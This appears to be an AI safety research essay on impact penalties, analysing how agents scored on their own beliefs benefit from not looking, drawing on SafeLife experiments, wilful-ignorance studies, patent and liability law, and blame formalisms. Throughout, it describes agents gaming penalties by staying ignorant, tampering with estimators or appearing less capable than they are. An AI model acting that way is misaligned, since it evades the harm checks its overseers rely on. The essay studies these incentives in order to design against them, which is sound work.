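These experiments tested exploration, so their results don't transfer directly to impact penalties. An exploring agent scores well by appearing to have visited many places, while an agent with an impact penalty scores well by appearing to have changed very little. But under either objective, an agent can score well by being uncertain instead of doing what the objective is meant to reward. The experiments also show that an agent can benefit from this without altering its estimator, since these agents could only move around a grid and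 their estimators worked perfectly in the main comparisons.

### An impact penalty in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid comes to life, dies or stays as it is depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. In SafeLife, an agent moves around the grid and creates or destroys cells. Depending on the task, it earns reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward.

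The penalty came from learned estimates. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program collected images of the game. A neural network learned to compress each image into a single number, which became the reward for an arbitrary auxiliary goal. Over another million steps, a second network learned to estimate how well the agent could do on that goal after each possible action. AUP then calculated the penalty in its usual way, by comparing the second network's estimates for acting and for doing nothing.

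The researchers scored side effects using the true state. They compared the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there if the game had run without the agent's interference. They did not use this score in training.

The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty. Its last column describes agents penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value.

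| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward with AUP | Penalty on all changes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain grey cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Maintain grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
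| Maintain grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

So an impact penalty based on a rough learned estimate reduced real damage to patterns that nobody had told the agents to protect. The simpler penalty on any change from the starting state often protected the green cells better. Turner and colleagues explain that three of the four worlds were static, so there the amount of change closely matched the side effect score. In the world where yellow cells kept appearing at random, agents with this simpler penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

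A cruder model even generally reduced side effects in these experiments: the agent did less damage when the researchers compressed each image into one number than when they used 4, 16 or 64. They suggest the more detailed auxiliary goals were harder to learn, which made the estimates worse. But the researchers chose how crude the model was, so the agent had no opportunity to choose a model that missed the damage it was about to do.

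The agent also couldn't exploit a belief-based penalty in the other ways. The researchers fixed the estimating network before the agent began training on the penalty, so the agent couldn't alter it. The program supplied the images, so the agent couldn't avoid observing them. The tasks never required the agent to decide whether to look for something hidden. Turner and colleagues note that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable worlds.

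Even for visible side effects, the experiments provide limited evidence. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents in the same worlds they had trained in. When the researchers gave an agent a new world in every episode of the easy task, side effects tended to increase, though they remained lower than without the penalty. As the researchers raised the penalty's weight, the agents became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

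### Incentives in planning and in training

The calculations for the tank and the pump assume that the robot finds the highest-scoring plan and follows it. Turner later cautioned that reward shapes an agent's behaviour in training and need not become the agent's goal. A robot trained with a belief-based penalty might never consider the penalty when it acts. If so, it would learn to alter its estimator only if it happened to do so during training and was rewarded more for it. That seems unlikely if the estimator runs on a computer that the robot can't reach.

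A robot could much more easily learn not to look. During training it tries different actions, so it will sometimes drain a tank without checking. Under the squared penalty, it earns 0.49 when it does this and an average of 0.43 when it checks, so training makes checking less common. The robot can acquire the habit without wanting to avoid knowing about the fish. Zamboni and colleagues' agents probably became uncertain in a similar way, since their training method makes actions more likely when they lead to higher scores. Training with a true-state penalty would make checking more common.

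Turner's caution applies less to the AI that Armstrong and Levinstein describe. Their AI uses R to choose between plans, so the penalty is part of its goal by design. If one plan is to change P′, the AI will evaluate that plan along with the others, and its choice may depend on whether it calculates R with the old P′ or the new one.

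## Do people and firms avoid knowledge when they are punished for what they knew?

People and firms also face penalties that depend on what they knew, and some respond by not finding out. In laboratory games, about 40% of participants turn down free information about whether their choice will hurt somebody else. Inattention and lack of interest explain much of this. There is less evidence about firms.

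Human evidence is useful here because the agents in the SafeLife and exploration experiments never had to decide whether to look for a hidden harm. People can make that decision and foresee that learning something will make an attractive option harder to justify. But how often people avoid information is a poor guide to how often a machine would, because people feel guilty, get bored and want to think well of themselves, while a trained agent responds to whatever raised its score in training. Only some of the human cases involve a penalty that somebody else imposes, and those are the closest to an impact penalty.

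### The wiggle-room experiment

The best-known experiment comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One person chooses between two options, A and B, which decide how much money that person and an anonymous partner receive. There are two versions of the game:

| Option | Conflicting version (chooser / partner) | Aligned version (chooser / partner) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
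| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the baseline condition, everyone played the conflicting version and saw all the payments. There, 74% of choosers picked B, giving up a dollar so that their partner would get four dollars more.

In the hidden condition, choosers see only their own payments. They know that each version is equally likely, and they can click a button to find out which one they are playing. According to the review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44% chose without clicking. Of all the choosers in the conflicting version, only 37% picked B, half the share in the baseline. Everyone in that version who had not clicked took the $6, while three quarters of those who had clicked picked B, giving up a dollar.

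The payments have the same structure as the two unread vials. A chooser who hasn't clicked expects the partner to get $3 on average under either option, so taking the extra dollar seems to do no harm. If B is the baseline, a belief-distance penalty for choosing A would be zero before clicking and positive afterward in both versions, even though A helps the partner in the aligned version.

Good's theorem can be used to judge how many people should have clicked. Suppose a chooser values each dollar for the partner at w dollars of their own. In the conflicting version, B is worth choosing if 4w is greater than 1, or w is above 0.25. Choosing A without clicking is worth 6 + 3w. Clicking and then picking the better option is worth 5 + 5w in the conflicting version and 6 + 5w in the aligned one. The average is 5.5 + 5w, which exceeds 6 + 3w exactly when w is above 0.25. So everyone who would pick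 B in the baseline should click, if they care only about how much money each person gets. The baseline suggests that at least 74% of choosers would pick B, but only 56% clicked.

Dana and colleagues conclude that many people behave fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Nobody fined the choosers or reprimanded them, so any punishment for knowing would have been a guilty conscience or a worse reputation, which they could avoid by not pressing the button.

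### How much of the ignorance is deliberate?

Some people might have skipped clicking the button because it takes a little effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both reasons by using paper folders. Choosers had to open either a folder that revealed the partner's payments or one that did not, and both took the same time and effort. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% stayed ignorant, and the share of fair choices in the conflicting version fell from 78% to 22%. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made choices. Still, the results make it unlikely that effort and delay are the whole explanation.

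Later studies give similar averages, but individual results vary widely. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of the subject, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. Grossman and Hua looked at 14 studies that used the original game and found that 45% avoided the information on average, with individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%.

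Vu and colleagues distinguish between people who stay ignorant so that they can be selfish and still think well of themselves and people who stay ignorant for other reasons. Two of the meta-analysts describe their test in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. People who had asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than people who had received it without asking. The meta-analysts argue that this gap would not exist if people skipped the information only out of confusion, laziness or indifference, so some of the ignorance must be an excuse.

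This argument works against confusion and laziness as explanations, provided that selfish and generous people are equally prone to them. It is weaker against indifference. Someone who will take the $6 whatever the partner gets has no use for the information, and may skip it without needing an excuse. The people who ask would then be more generous on average, which would produce the same gap.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, used a better control, in which the money that would have gone to the chooser goes to a third person. The chooser can't gain from either option, so there is no selfish act to excuse, and anyone who wants to look fair can click and then choose the fair option without losing anything. People who still don't click must have some other reason.

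Many people still avoided the information when they had nothing to gain from ignorance. Across six studies with 6,421 subjects, people avoided information more often when their own money was at stake, so self-image does play a part. But its estimated effect was less than half of what researchers would infer by comparing how many people stay ignorant with how many are selfish when they know the payments. In an earlier version of the paper, with 4,626 subjects, Exley and Kessler reported that 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained when self-image could not be the cause. If 50 people in a hundred avoid the information in the ordinary game, roughly 33 to 40 would avoid it even with nothing to gain. Exley and Kessler suggest that possible reasons include inattention, confusion, laziness, and a dislike of bad news or of weighing one person's interests against another's.

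The remaining avoidance does look deliberate. Grossman and van der Weele (2013) found that some people would pay to stay ignorant, which laziness can't explain. Many also looked at the partner's payments after making their choice but not before, so they were curious about the payments and avoided seeing them only while the information could still affect their choice.

Epperson and Gerster found similar evidence outside the laboratory. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, they studied what people knew about farming practices and how much meat from intensive farms they ate, including at university canteens. The people who preferred to avoid free information about farming responded to it most when they received it, so their avoidance is hard to explain as indifference. However, the response disappeared within two weeks.

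Small changes to an experiment's set-up can matter as much as people's motives. Grossman and Hua report that people stay ignorant much less often when they have to actively choose whether to know, and less often still when the information appears unless they decline it. Ignorance rises under time pressure. Some experiments, including one in Norway, found that hiding information had no effect on generosity.

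### When somebody else does the punishing

None of this shows that people avoid information to escape punishment by others. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added a third person who saw what the chooser had done and could punish it. When the outcome was unfair, third parties punished choosers less if they had stayed ignorant than if they had looked first. Staying ignorant therefore protected choosers, as it would under a belief-based penalty. The protection was only partial, because third parties also punished the decision to stay ignorant, even when the outcome turned out to be fair.

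This experiment shows that people punish in ways that reward ignorance. It is weaker evidence that people stay ignorant to escape punishment, and one large study suggests that private guilt matters more. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 7,978 participants. It also helps address a weakness of earlier research, in which most participants were European or American. The study found wilful ignorance across countries, and people who were more prone to guilt responded more to information. Being observed by strangers barely changed how generous people were, but that is a mild threat compared with a court that can award damages.

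An organisation can also arrange for its decision-makers not to hear things, through the instructions it gives its staff. Grossman and Hua describe something similar in an experiment where advisers who knew the partner's payments competed for choosers' business. Choosers who did not want to know sought out advisers who kept quiet, so the informed advisers did little to reduce ignorance.

### Patents that engineers don't read

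US patent law applies a true-state penalty and a belief-based penalty to the same act. A firm that sells a product covered by someone else's patent owes ordinary damages even if it has never heard of the patent. A judge can award up to three times that amount, but courts generally do so only if the firm infringed deliberately, which requires that it knew about the patent.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a planned product infringes a patent. Ordinary damages would be $1 million, tripled damages would be $3 million, and a redesign that avoids the patent would cost $600,000. A search is free and would reveal the patent. If the owner is certain to sue, the firm should search, because it can then redesign the product if it finds a patent. This lowers its expected cost from $100,000 to $60,000.

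Now suppose the owner would notice and sue only 30% of the time. A firm that doesn't search expects to pay 0.1 × 0.3 × $1 million = $30,000. A firm that searches and finds the patent would expect to pay $900,000 if it carried on, so it redesigns. The expected cost of searching is therefore $60,000 again, twice that of not searching. If damages were $1 million whether or not the firm knew about the patent, searching would make no difference, since a firm that found the patent would carry on and expect to pay $300,000, the same as if it had not looked. So the higher damages for knowing infringement discourage searching because the penalty for actual infringement is unreliable.

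A 1983 ruling gave firms more reason to avoid reading patents. In *Underwater Devices v. Morrison-Knudsen*, the federal appeals court for patent cases held that a firm that knew of a patent had to take care to find out whether it was infringing, normally by getting a lawyer's opinion before going ahead. The duty began only once the firm knew of the patent, so engineers who read patents could create expensive obligations for their employer.

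The most direct evidence that firms responded comes from hearings held by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. Its 2003 report *To Promote Innovation* describes participants who said they did not read their competitors' patents because they feared triple damages. These participants named the penalty as their reason, which no one in the wiggle-room experiments could do. But they may have wanted the law relaxed, and their testimony does not establish what share of engineers avoided patents. Engineers also have ordinary reasons not to read patents, which are long and written in legal language, and a complicated product may involve thousands of them.

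Courts and Congress then changed the rules several times. In *In re Seagate* (2007), the appeals court dropped the duty of care and required patent owners to show that the firm had acted despite an objectively high likelihood that it was infringing a valid patent. In 2011 Congress barred patent owners from using a firm's failure to get a lawyer's opinion to prove that it had infringed wilfully. In *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected the *Seagate* test as too rigid. Under that test, a firm that had copied an invention on purpose could escape increased damages if its lawyers found a reasonable defence at trial. The Supreme Court told judges to look at what the firm knew when it acted. Justice Breyer added in a separate opinion that a firm should not face increased damages merely because it knew about the patent.

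If fear of triple damages was the main reason engineers didn't read patents, they should have read more after 2007 and perhaps fewer after 2016. It is hard to tell whether they did, because firms don't normally publish what their engineers read. Their reading may also have changed little, because even under *Seagate* a firm that had never known of a patent was safe from increased damages, so a cautious lawyer could have kept advising engineers not to read patents.

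### Factories that inspect themselves

A factory that checks its own compliance with environmental law has a similar problem, since an audit may turn an unknown violation into a known one. Some US environmental statutes punish knowing violations more severely, and an audit report can serve as evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to remove this deterrent to auditing with its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000. If a firm finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and fixes it, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. It cuts that part by 75% if the firm meets the other conditions but found the violation another way. The agency can still recover whatever the firm saved by breaking the rules.

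Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution for those violations, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. The first result is what one would expect if penalties had been keeping firms quiet. However, disclosure counts can't show whether immunity led firms to look harder for problems or only to disclose ones they already knew about. The effect of enforcement is ambiguous in the same way, though a factory that expects an inspector to find a leak has less to gain from not looking for it.

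## Can the penalty rest on what the agent could reasonably have known?

The penalty can rest on what the agent could reasonably have known. This version gives sensible answers in all three of the tank, vials and storm cases, which neither belief-based penalty does. The robot gains nothing by staying ignorant if the penalty assumes that it looked. People already punish each other on roughly this basis, as when third parties in the wiggle-room game punished choosers for not clicking. But somebody has to decide which inquiries were worth making and what they would have shown. That takes a measure of harm and a standard of competent reasoning, and the designers can't leave either to the robot.

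### Facts, beliefs and evidence in ethics

Moral philosophers disagree about whether what a person ought to do depends on the facts or on what the person knows. Derek Parfit thought that "wrong" has several senses and that we need all of them. According to *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine, he calls an act wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the person's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe were true.

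Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* repeats an example from Michael Zimmerman's book on the subject. Jill is a doctor with three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A would in fact work best, Jill believes that B would, and the evidence available to her supports C. Under what Zimmerman calls the Objective View, she should prescribe A, and under the Subjective View, she should prescribe B. He defends the Prospective View, which favors C because it weighs each outcome by the probability that the evidence warrants.

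The evidence-relative sense looks like the natural model for a reasonable-knowledge penalty, but "available evidence" is ambiguous. It could mean only the evidence Jill already has, or it could include an unread leaflet in her drawer. The robot at the murky tank reasons correctly from the evidence it has, which supports a 0.1 probability of fish. If only that evidence counts, the robot made no mistake by not looking. A penalty that gives the robot a reason to look must also count evidence it could have obtained.

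(Parfit also adds a sense of "wrong" relative to the person's moral beliefs. It has no counterpart here, because the designers decide what counts as harm.)

### Blame relative to what someone knew

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula for blame that works with any of these states of knowledge. They start with responsibility, which depends on the facts alone. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one vote, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

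Blame is the average of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible before acting:

blame = Σ P(situation) · (responsibility in that situation)

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Responsibility resembles a true-state penalty, and blame resembles an expected-change penalty.

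Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. If the doctor had no idea that the drug could do this, his blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known, because the medical literature documents the danger, and so should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he would then have had, his blame is high. Chockler and Halpern don't choose between the two. They say it is the lawyer's job to persuade the court, and they note that different legal theories have used a person's actual beliefs, the beliefs the person should have had, and the beliefs the person holds after the event.

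The doctor was wrong about how the drug works, not only about this patient. The robot made a similar mistake because its model leaves out chlorine. If the formula uses the beliefs the robot should have had, the robot's penalty need not be 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, develop the idea with AI agents partly in mind. They compare the action a with an alternative a′ by asking how much more likely a makes the bad outcome:

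δ = max( 0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′) )

This subtracts one overall probability from another, as a belief-distance penalty does, so the two definitions of blame disagree about the unread vials. Suppose the bad outcome is that the nurse takes the wrong drug. The robot thinks its swap has a 0.5 probability of causing this, so its blame under the 2004 definition is 0.5. But the nurse is equally likely to take the wrong drug if the robot does nothing, so δ is 0. If the robot had read the labels and seen that the right drug was on the left, both measures would be 1.

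Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also let cost reduce blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death. They multiply δ by

(N − extra cost of a′) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and they take the highest result over all the alternatives. Suppose Tom has a 0.8 probability of dying unless Bob helps, and helping would cost Bob 3. If N is 4, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. If N is 30, it is 0.72. They accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

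They are firmer than Chockler and Halpern about whose probabilities to use. They don't want to use the person's own probabilities when a driver who has had several beers sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely, or when a lazy doctor who never read the warnings sincerely thinks a drug is safe. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had after reading the literature. Their formula can take whatever probabilities its user thinks appropriate, so it still doesn't determine how much a doctor ought to read.

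Zimmerman would object to blaming many such people. He argues that we can blame someone for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance is itself blameworthy, which requires an earlier act that the person believed was wrong. The lazy doctor may never have believed he was doing anything wrong. But a penalty on an AI doesn't have to be deserved. It is meant to make the AI look, and it can do that even if the AI never believed that not looking was wrong.

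### A working rule

The cost of looking suggests a way to fill the gap: penalise the agent as if it had made every observation that was worth its cost. To apply this, designers first give each action in each possible state a score, which is the task reward minus μ times the harm. The value of an inquiry is then

V = (expected score of the best choice after the inquiry) − (expected score of the best choice without it)

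The inquiry is due if V is greater than its cost. Let b* be what a competent reasoner would have believed after the due inquiries, given the results they would actually have had. The penalty is

R = D( forecast from b* if the agent acts, forecast from b* if it does nothing )

This is a belief-distance penalty, but it uses b* where the ordinary version uses the agent's own beliefs.

In the vials case, suppose that replacing the right drug with the wrong one is a harm of 1. A robot that swaps the vials without reading the labels gains 0.5 and does that harm half the time, so its expected score is 0, the same as for leaving them alone. A robot that reads the labels can swap the vials only when the wrong drug is on the left, for an average score of 0.25. Reading is therefore worth 0.25 and takes almost no effort, so the robot could reasonably be expected to do it. Under b*, the positions of the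 drugs are certain, and the penalty for replacing the right drug is 1 even if the robot never read the labels.

The storm is different because no inquiry the agent could feasibly make would change the forecast for either city. The agent therefore isn't required to make one, and the penalty for opening the window stays at 0.

Looking into the tank is worth 0.05, more than the 0.02 lost by looking, so looking is due as well. The penalty for draining the tank without looking is then the same as if the robot had looked, so the robot does better to look, as it would under a true-state penalty. Even squaring the probability no longer stops the robot from looking, because under b* the probability of fish is either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither.

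The rule restores the condition that Good's theorem requires. Once an inquiry is due, the penalty for an action depends on the state of the world and not on whether the agent inquired, so the robot can no longer benefit from refusing to read a label.

Designers have to value whole plans of inquiry rather than single observations, because the value of one observation can depend on which others are made. A camera and a water sample might each reveal the fish for 0.02, but after using one there is no point in using the other. The doctor would have saved a life by both reading about the drug and measuring the patient's blood pressure, but either inquiry alone may have been worthless. The reading wouldn't tell him whether this patient was at risk, and the measurement wouldn't help if he didn't know that blood pressure mattered.

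The penalty also has to account for anything the agent happens to know. Suppose the probability of a fish in the outlet pipe is 0.01, and inspecting the pipe has a downside of 0.02 but a benefit of only 0.005. The robot isn't required to inspect. But if it sees a tail in the pipe by luck and drains the tank anyway, the penalty should be 1.

Finally, the robot must not be able to escape an inquiry by making it difficult or impossible. A robot that peels off the labels before it starts work can't read them afterwards. We should therefore judge it by the inquiries it could have made before it peeled them off, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge the drunk driver by more than what he believed while driving.

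### What liability law shows about learning

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) covers the law that determines when the victim of an accident can recover losses from whoever caused it. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law required. Strict liability is close to a true-state penalty, while negligence can be close to a belief-based or a reasonable-knowledge penalty, depending on how courts define the care required.

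*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examined how strict liability and negligence affect the incentive to learn about risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's result that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care, whereas negligence may or may not, depending on the details of the rule.

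For example, suppose a firm can test a product before selling it. With probability 0.2 the product is dangerous and an accident would do damage of 100; otherwise an accident would do damage of 10. Precautions cost 4 and lower the probability of an accident from 0.1 to 0.02. They are worth taking for a product known to be dangerous, where they reduce the total expected cost from 10 to 6, but not for a safe or untested one. Testing lets the firm take precautions only where they help, which lowers the total expected cost from 2.8 to 2.0, so a test is worth 0.8 to society.

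| Liability rule | Firm's expected cost without a test | With a free test | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Negligence, judged as if the firm had tested | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In the second row, the firm never pays for an accident if it hasn't tested, because precautions make no sense for an untested product, so testing can only oblige it to spend 4 on a dangerous one. In the third row, the firm wants to test too much. If it tests and takes precautions, it escapes all liability, even for the expected damage of 2 that a dangerous product still does. It would therefore pay 1.0 for a test that is worth only 0.8 to society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell, in another article from 1992, found that negligence, for this reason, gives people too much incentive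 to acquire information.

Shavell's condition is that the negligence rule must require, or assume, the right amount of inquiry. The working rule does this by judging the firm as if it had tested when the test was worth its cost, and as untested otherwise. If the test costs 0.5, it is worth doing, and the firm tests because its total cost is 1.3 with the test and 2.0 without it. If the test costs 1.0, it isn't worth doing, so the court judges the firm as untested and the firm reasonably skips the test.

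Insurance complicates this, because Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that risk-averse injurers who can insure themselves may prefer not to learn about a risk under either kind of liability. Learning risks bad news about their own costs, which insured people can avoid by staying ignorant. An agent that maximises its expected reward isn't risk-averse in this way, so the simpler result is a better guide to its behaviour. But the insurance finding may apply to the insured company that decides which sensors to give the agent.

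### Evidence that nobody else can check

These results assume that a court can find out what care the injurer took, but often it can check only part of what the injurer knew. A patient's test results are on file, but what the doctor noticed during the examination may not be. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) models this problem. An agent sees two signals about whether a risky project will succeed, then decides whether to undertake it. A court can later verify only one of the signals. Some agents want to undertake only good projects, while biased agents want to undertake any project. If a project fails, the court uses the verifiable signal to judge whether the agent was biased, and decides on a punishment.

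They find that a more accurate unverifiable signal always improves decisions overall, but a more accurate verifiable signal can worsen them through a chilling effect. Well-meaning agents abandon good projects because they fear that a court will misread a failure.

Suppose good and bad projects are equally common. A well-meaning agent values success at 1 and failure at −1, while a biased agent gets 1 from any project. The agent sees two signals of whether a project is good, one that a court can verify and one that it can't. The unverifiable signal is right 80% of the time. The court imposes a fixed punishment whenever a project fails after an unfavourable verifiable signal. If the verifiable signal is right 60% of the time, a punishment of 1.4 deters the biased agent when both signals are unfavourable. A well-meaning agent whose unverifiable signal is favourable still goes ahead, because the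 project has a 73% chance of success. If the verifiable signal is instead right 70% of the time, that project has a 63% chance of success and is still worth doing. But the well-meaning agent will go ahead only if the punishment is below about 0.71, and deterring the biased agent takes more than 1.1, so no fixed punishment can deter the biased agent without also stopping the worthwhile project.

A reasonable-knowledge penalty could have the same effect on an AI. Designers can log every file an agent opened, but they may not be able to tell what it recognised in them. A robot that has drained thousands of tanks might correctly judge from faint ripples that one is empty, even though a cheap test strip suggests fish. If the penalty uses only the strip, the robot learns to trust the strip and ignore the ripples, and a better strip could make this worse. Kuvalekar and colleagues take the agent's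 information as given, so their model doesn't show how such a penalty would affect the agent's decision to look.

### The rule needs a measure of harm

An impact penalty is attractive partly because designers don't have to say which changes are bad. The working rule loses some of this advantage, because designers can't judge how much an inquiry is worth without saying which bad changes it might prevent.

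Suppose the designers refuse to say how harmful each change is, and give every change a harm of 1. Swapping the vials then gains 0.5 and does a harm of 1, whichever way round they are. The best choice is to leave them alone whatever the labels say, so reading the labels has no value and the rule doesn't require it. Under b*, each drug still has a probability of one half of being on the left, with or without a swap, so a blind swap gets a penalty of 0, even though the rule is meant to prevent that carelessness.

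The measure of harm can be fairly rough, though, because it only has to identify which inquiries are due. If the death of the fish counts as h, looking into the tank is worth 0.1h − 0.05 for any h between 0.5 and 5. This exceeds the 0.02 lost by looking whenever h is above 0.7. Designers whose estimate of h is a quarter too low would still conclude that the robot should have looked. Leaving out a harm altogether is more serious, because no inquiry into it would ever be due and the robot could go on causing it without a penalty. Designers therefore still face the old difficulty of listing every vase, though here they only have to list what is worth checking.

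### Who decides what the agent could have known?

To determine which inquiries the robot should have made, the rule needs a reference reasoner, meaning a competent agent whose conclusions from the same evidence set the standard. This could be a human expert, a model that the designers trust, or a second AI. The robot's own probabilities can't set the standard, because a robot that badly underestimates the chance of fish will conclude that it had no reason to look.

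The undetectability measure already uses a similar standard, the ideal estimator P. Armstrong and Levinstein assume that the agent's limited estimator P′ can form estimates about a better reasoner, much as a patient can guess what a specialist would say. An agent whose penalty depended on what it could reasonably have known would need the same ability in order to predict that penalty before acting.

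But P is the wrong reference reasoner for this purpose. It uses evidence from decades after the act, and it also has unlimited computing power, so it treats everything that follows from the evidence as known. Given precise enough data about the air, it could work out where the storm would go, and opening the window would carry a penalty again. It would also know the contents of any encrypted file whose key could be found by trying every possibility. A reasonable reference reasoner needs limits on how much it can compute as well as on how much evidence it can gather.

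Applying this standard also requires working out what an inquiry would have shown, which is harder than counting dead fish. A dead fish in the drain shows that there were fish in the tank, but not that the robot would have seen them if it had looked. In a simulation, designers can run the look that the robot skipped, but elsewhere they have to estimate its result. Suppose a camera detects fish nine times out of ten when they are there. If a fish has died, there is a 0.9 probability that a look would have shown it, for a penalty of 1. Otherwise, the robot would have looked, seen nothing, and been left with a probability of about 0.01 that there were fish in the tank, for a penalty of 0.01. The best estimate of the penalty is then about 0.90. So this standard requires the same information about the true state as a true-state penalty does, plus information about how likely a look was to reveal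 it.

Hindsight can distort the estimate. Chockler and Halpern point out that after the patient dies, the doctor will probably think it more likely that the drug was responsible, so she is more to blame judged by her later beliefs than by her earlier ones. A reference reasoner that knows the outcome may likewise treat the harm as easier to foresee than it was.

### More ability means more to answer for

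As an AI gets better instruments and reasons faster, inquiries take less effort, so it can reasonably be expected to make more of them. Designers often want this, since an AI that could easily forecast the storm should not be free to redirect it by opening windows.

But a standard that depends on the agent's own abilities gives its owner a reason to choose a less capable agent. A robot that can't read can't check the labels, so it gets a penalty of only 0.5 each time it swaps vials, while a robot that can read gets a penalty of 1. A hospital that trains or buys robots according to their reward would end up with the one that can't read.

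The penalty could instead use a fixed standard that doesn't vary with the individual, like the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law. The robot that can't read would then face the full penalty, and would learn to leave medicine alone. But a fixed standard would excuse very capable AIs for ignoring dangers that only they could have noticed. Designers could use whichever of the two standards requires more inquiry. They would then need to know accurately what the AI can do, and an AI that benefits from a lower standard has a reason to appear less capable than it is.

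### Harm that remains after a proper inquiry

In the product example, a firm that tests a dangerous product and takes precautions pays 4 of the total cost of 6, and the victims bear the other 2. If the firm earns 5 from selling the product, it will go ahead, leaving everyone together worse off by 1. An AI will likewise act too often if its designers waive the penalty whenever it has made reasonable inquiries.

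The working rule avoids the simplest version of this because it doesn't treat a proper inquiry as a complete excuse. A robot that has looked into the tank still gets a penalty equal to the probability of fish that remains after looking. If that probability is 0.05 and draining the tank earns only 0.02, the robot leaves the tank alone.

A penalty based on what the agent could reasonably have known can't prevent harms that the reference reasoner didn't foresee. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 unfamiliar actions that gain 0.01 each, and one of them does a harm of 50 that no inquiry would have revealed. The total gain is 10, and the penalty is 0 if the reference reasoner gives that harm no probability. If the reasoner has a record of similar actions, it can expect about one in a thousand to cause such a harm. The expected harm of each action is then 0.05, which exceeds the gain of 0.01, so the penalty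 stops all of them. The reasoner can therefore allow for a kind of accident without predicting any particular one, but only if someone has recorded how often such accidents happen.

### When looking does harm

An inquiry is also an action, and it may harm other people. Suppose an office assistant gains 0.5 by deleting old files, with a 0.1 probability that somebody still needs them, which would be a harm of 1. It could find out by reading everyone's private messages. The numbers are the same as for the tank, so the inquiry is worth 0.05, and it takes the assistant almost no time. If the designers count only the burden on the assistant, the inquiry is due, and an assistant that deletes the files without reading the messages, out of respect for people's privacy, gets the same penalty as one that reads the messages and deletes the files anyway. If they count the loss of privacy as a harm of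 0.2, the inquiry isn't due, and the penalty for deleting the files is 0.1.

The costs in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, such as effort, danger and emotional upheaval, fall on the person who acts. Their definition leaves it partly to the modeller to decide which costs to include, so a designer could add costs that fall on everyone else, but would have to think of each one and put a number on it.

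Some inquiries damage the thing they examine, as a hot lamp would damage the fish. So the robot may need to check whether it is safe to look, and before that, whether the check is safe. The checks must end eventually because even perfect information about the fish is worth only 0.05. If looking uses up 0.02 of that, at most 0.03 is left for everything else, including any harm done by looking.

That limit applies to one tank, but an AI that does many jobs has a separate reason to inquire for each. As its instruments improve, it can easily find out more of what happens around it. A cleaning robot that could hear through walls would be at fault for not listening, unless its designers had also penalized it for listening.

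## What other fixes have been proposed, and what does each cost?

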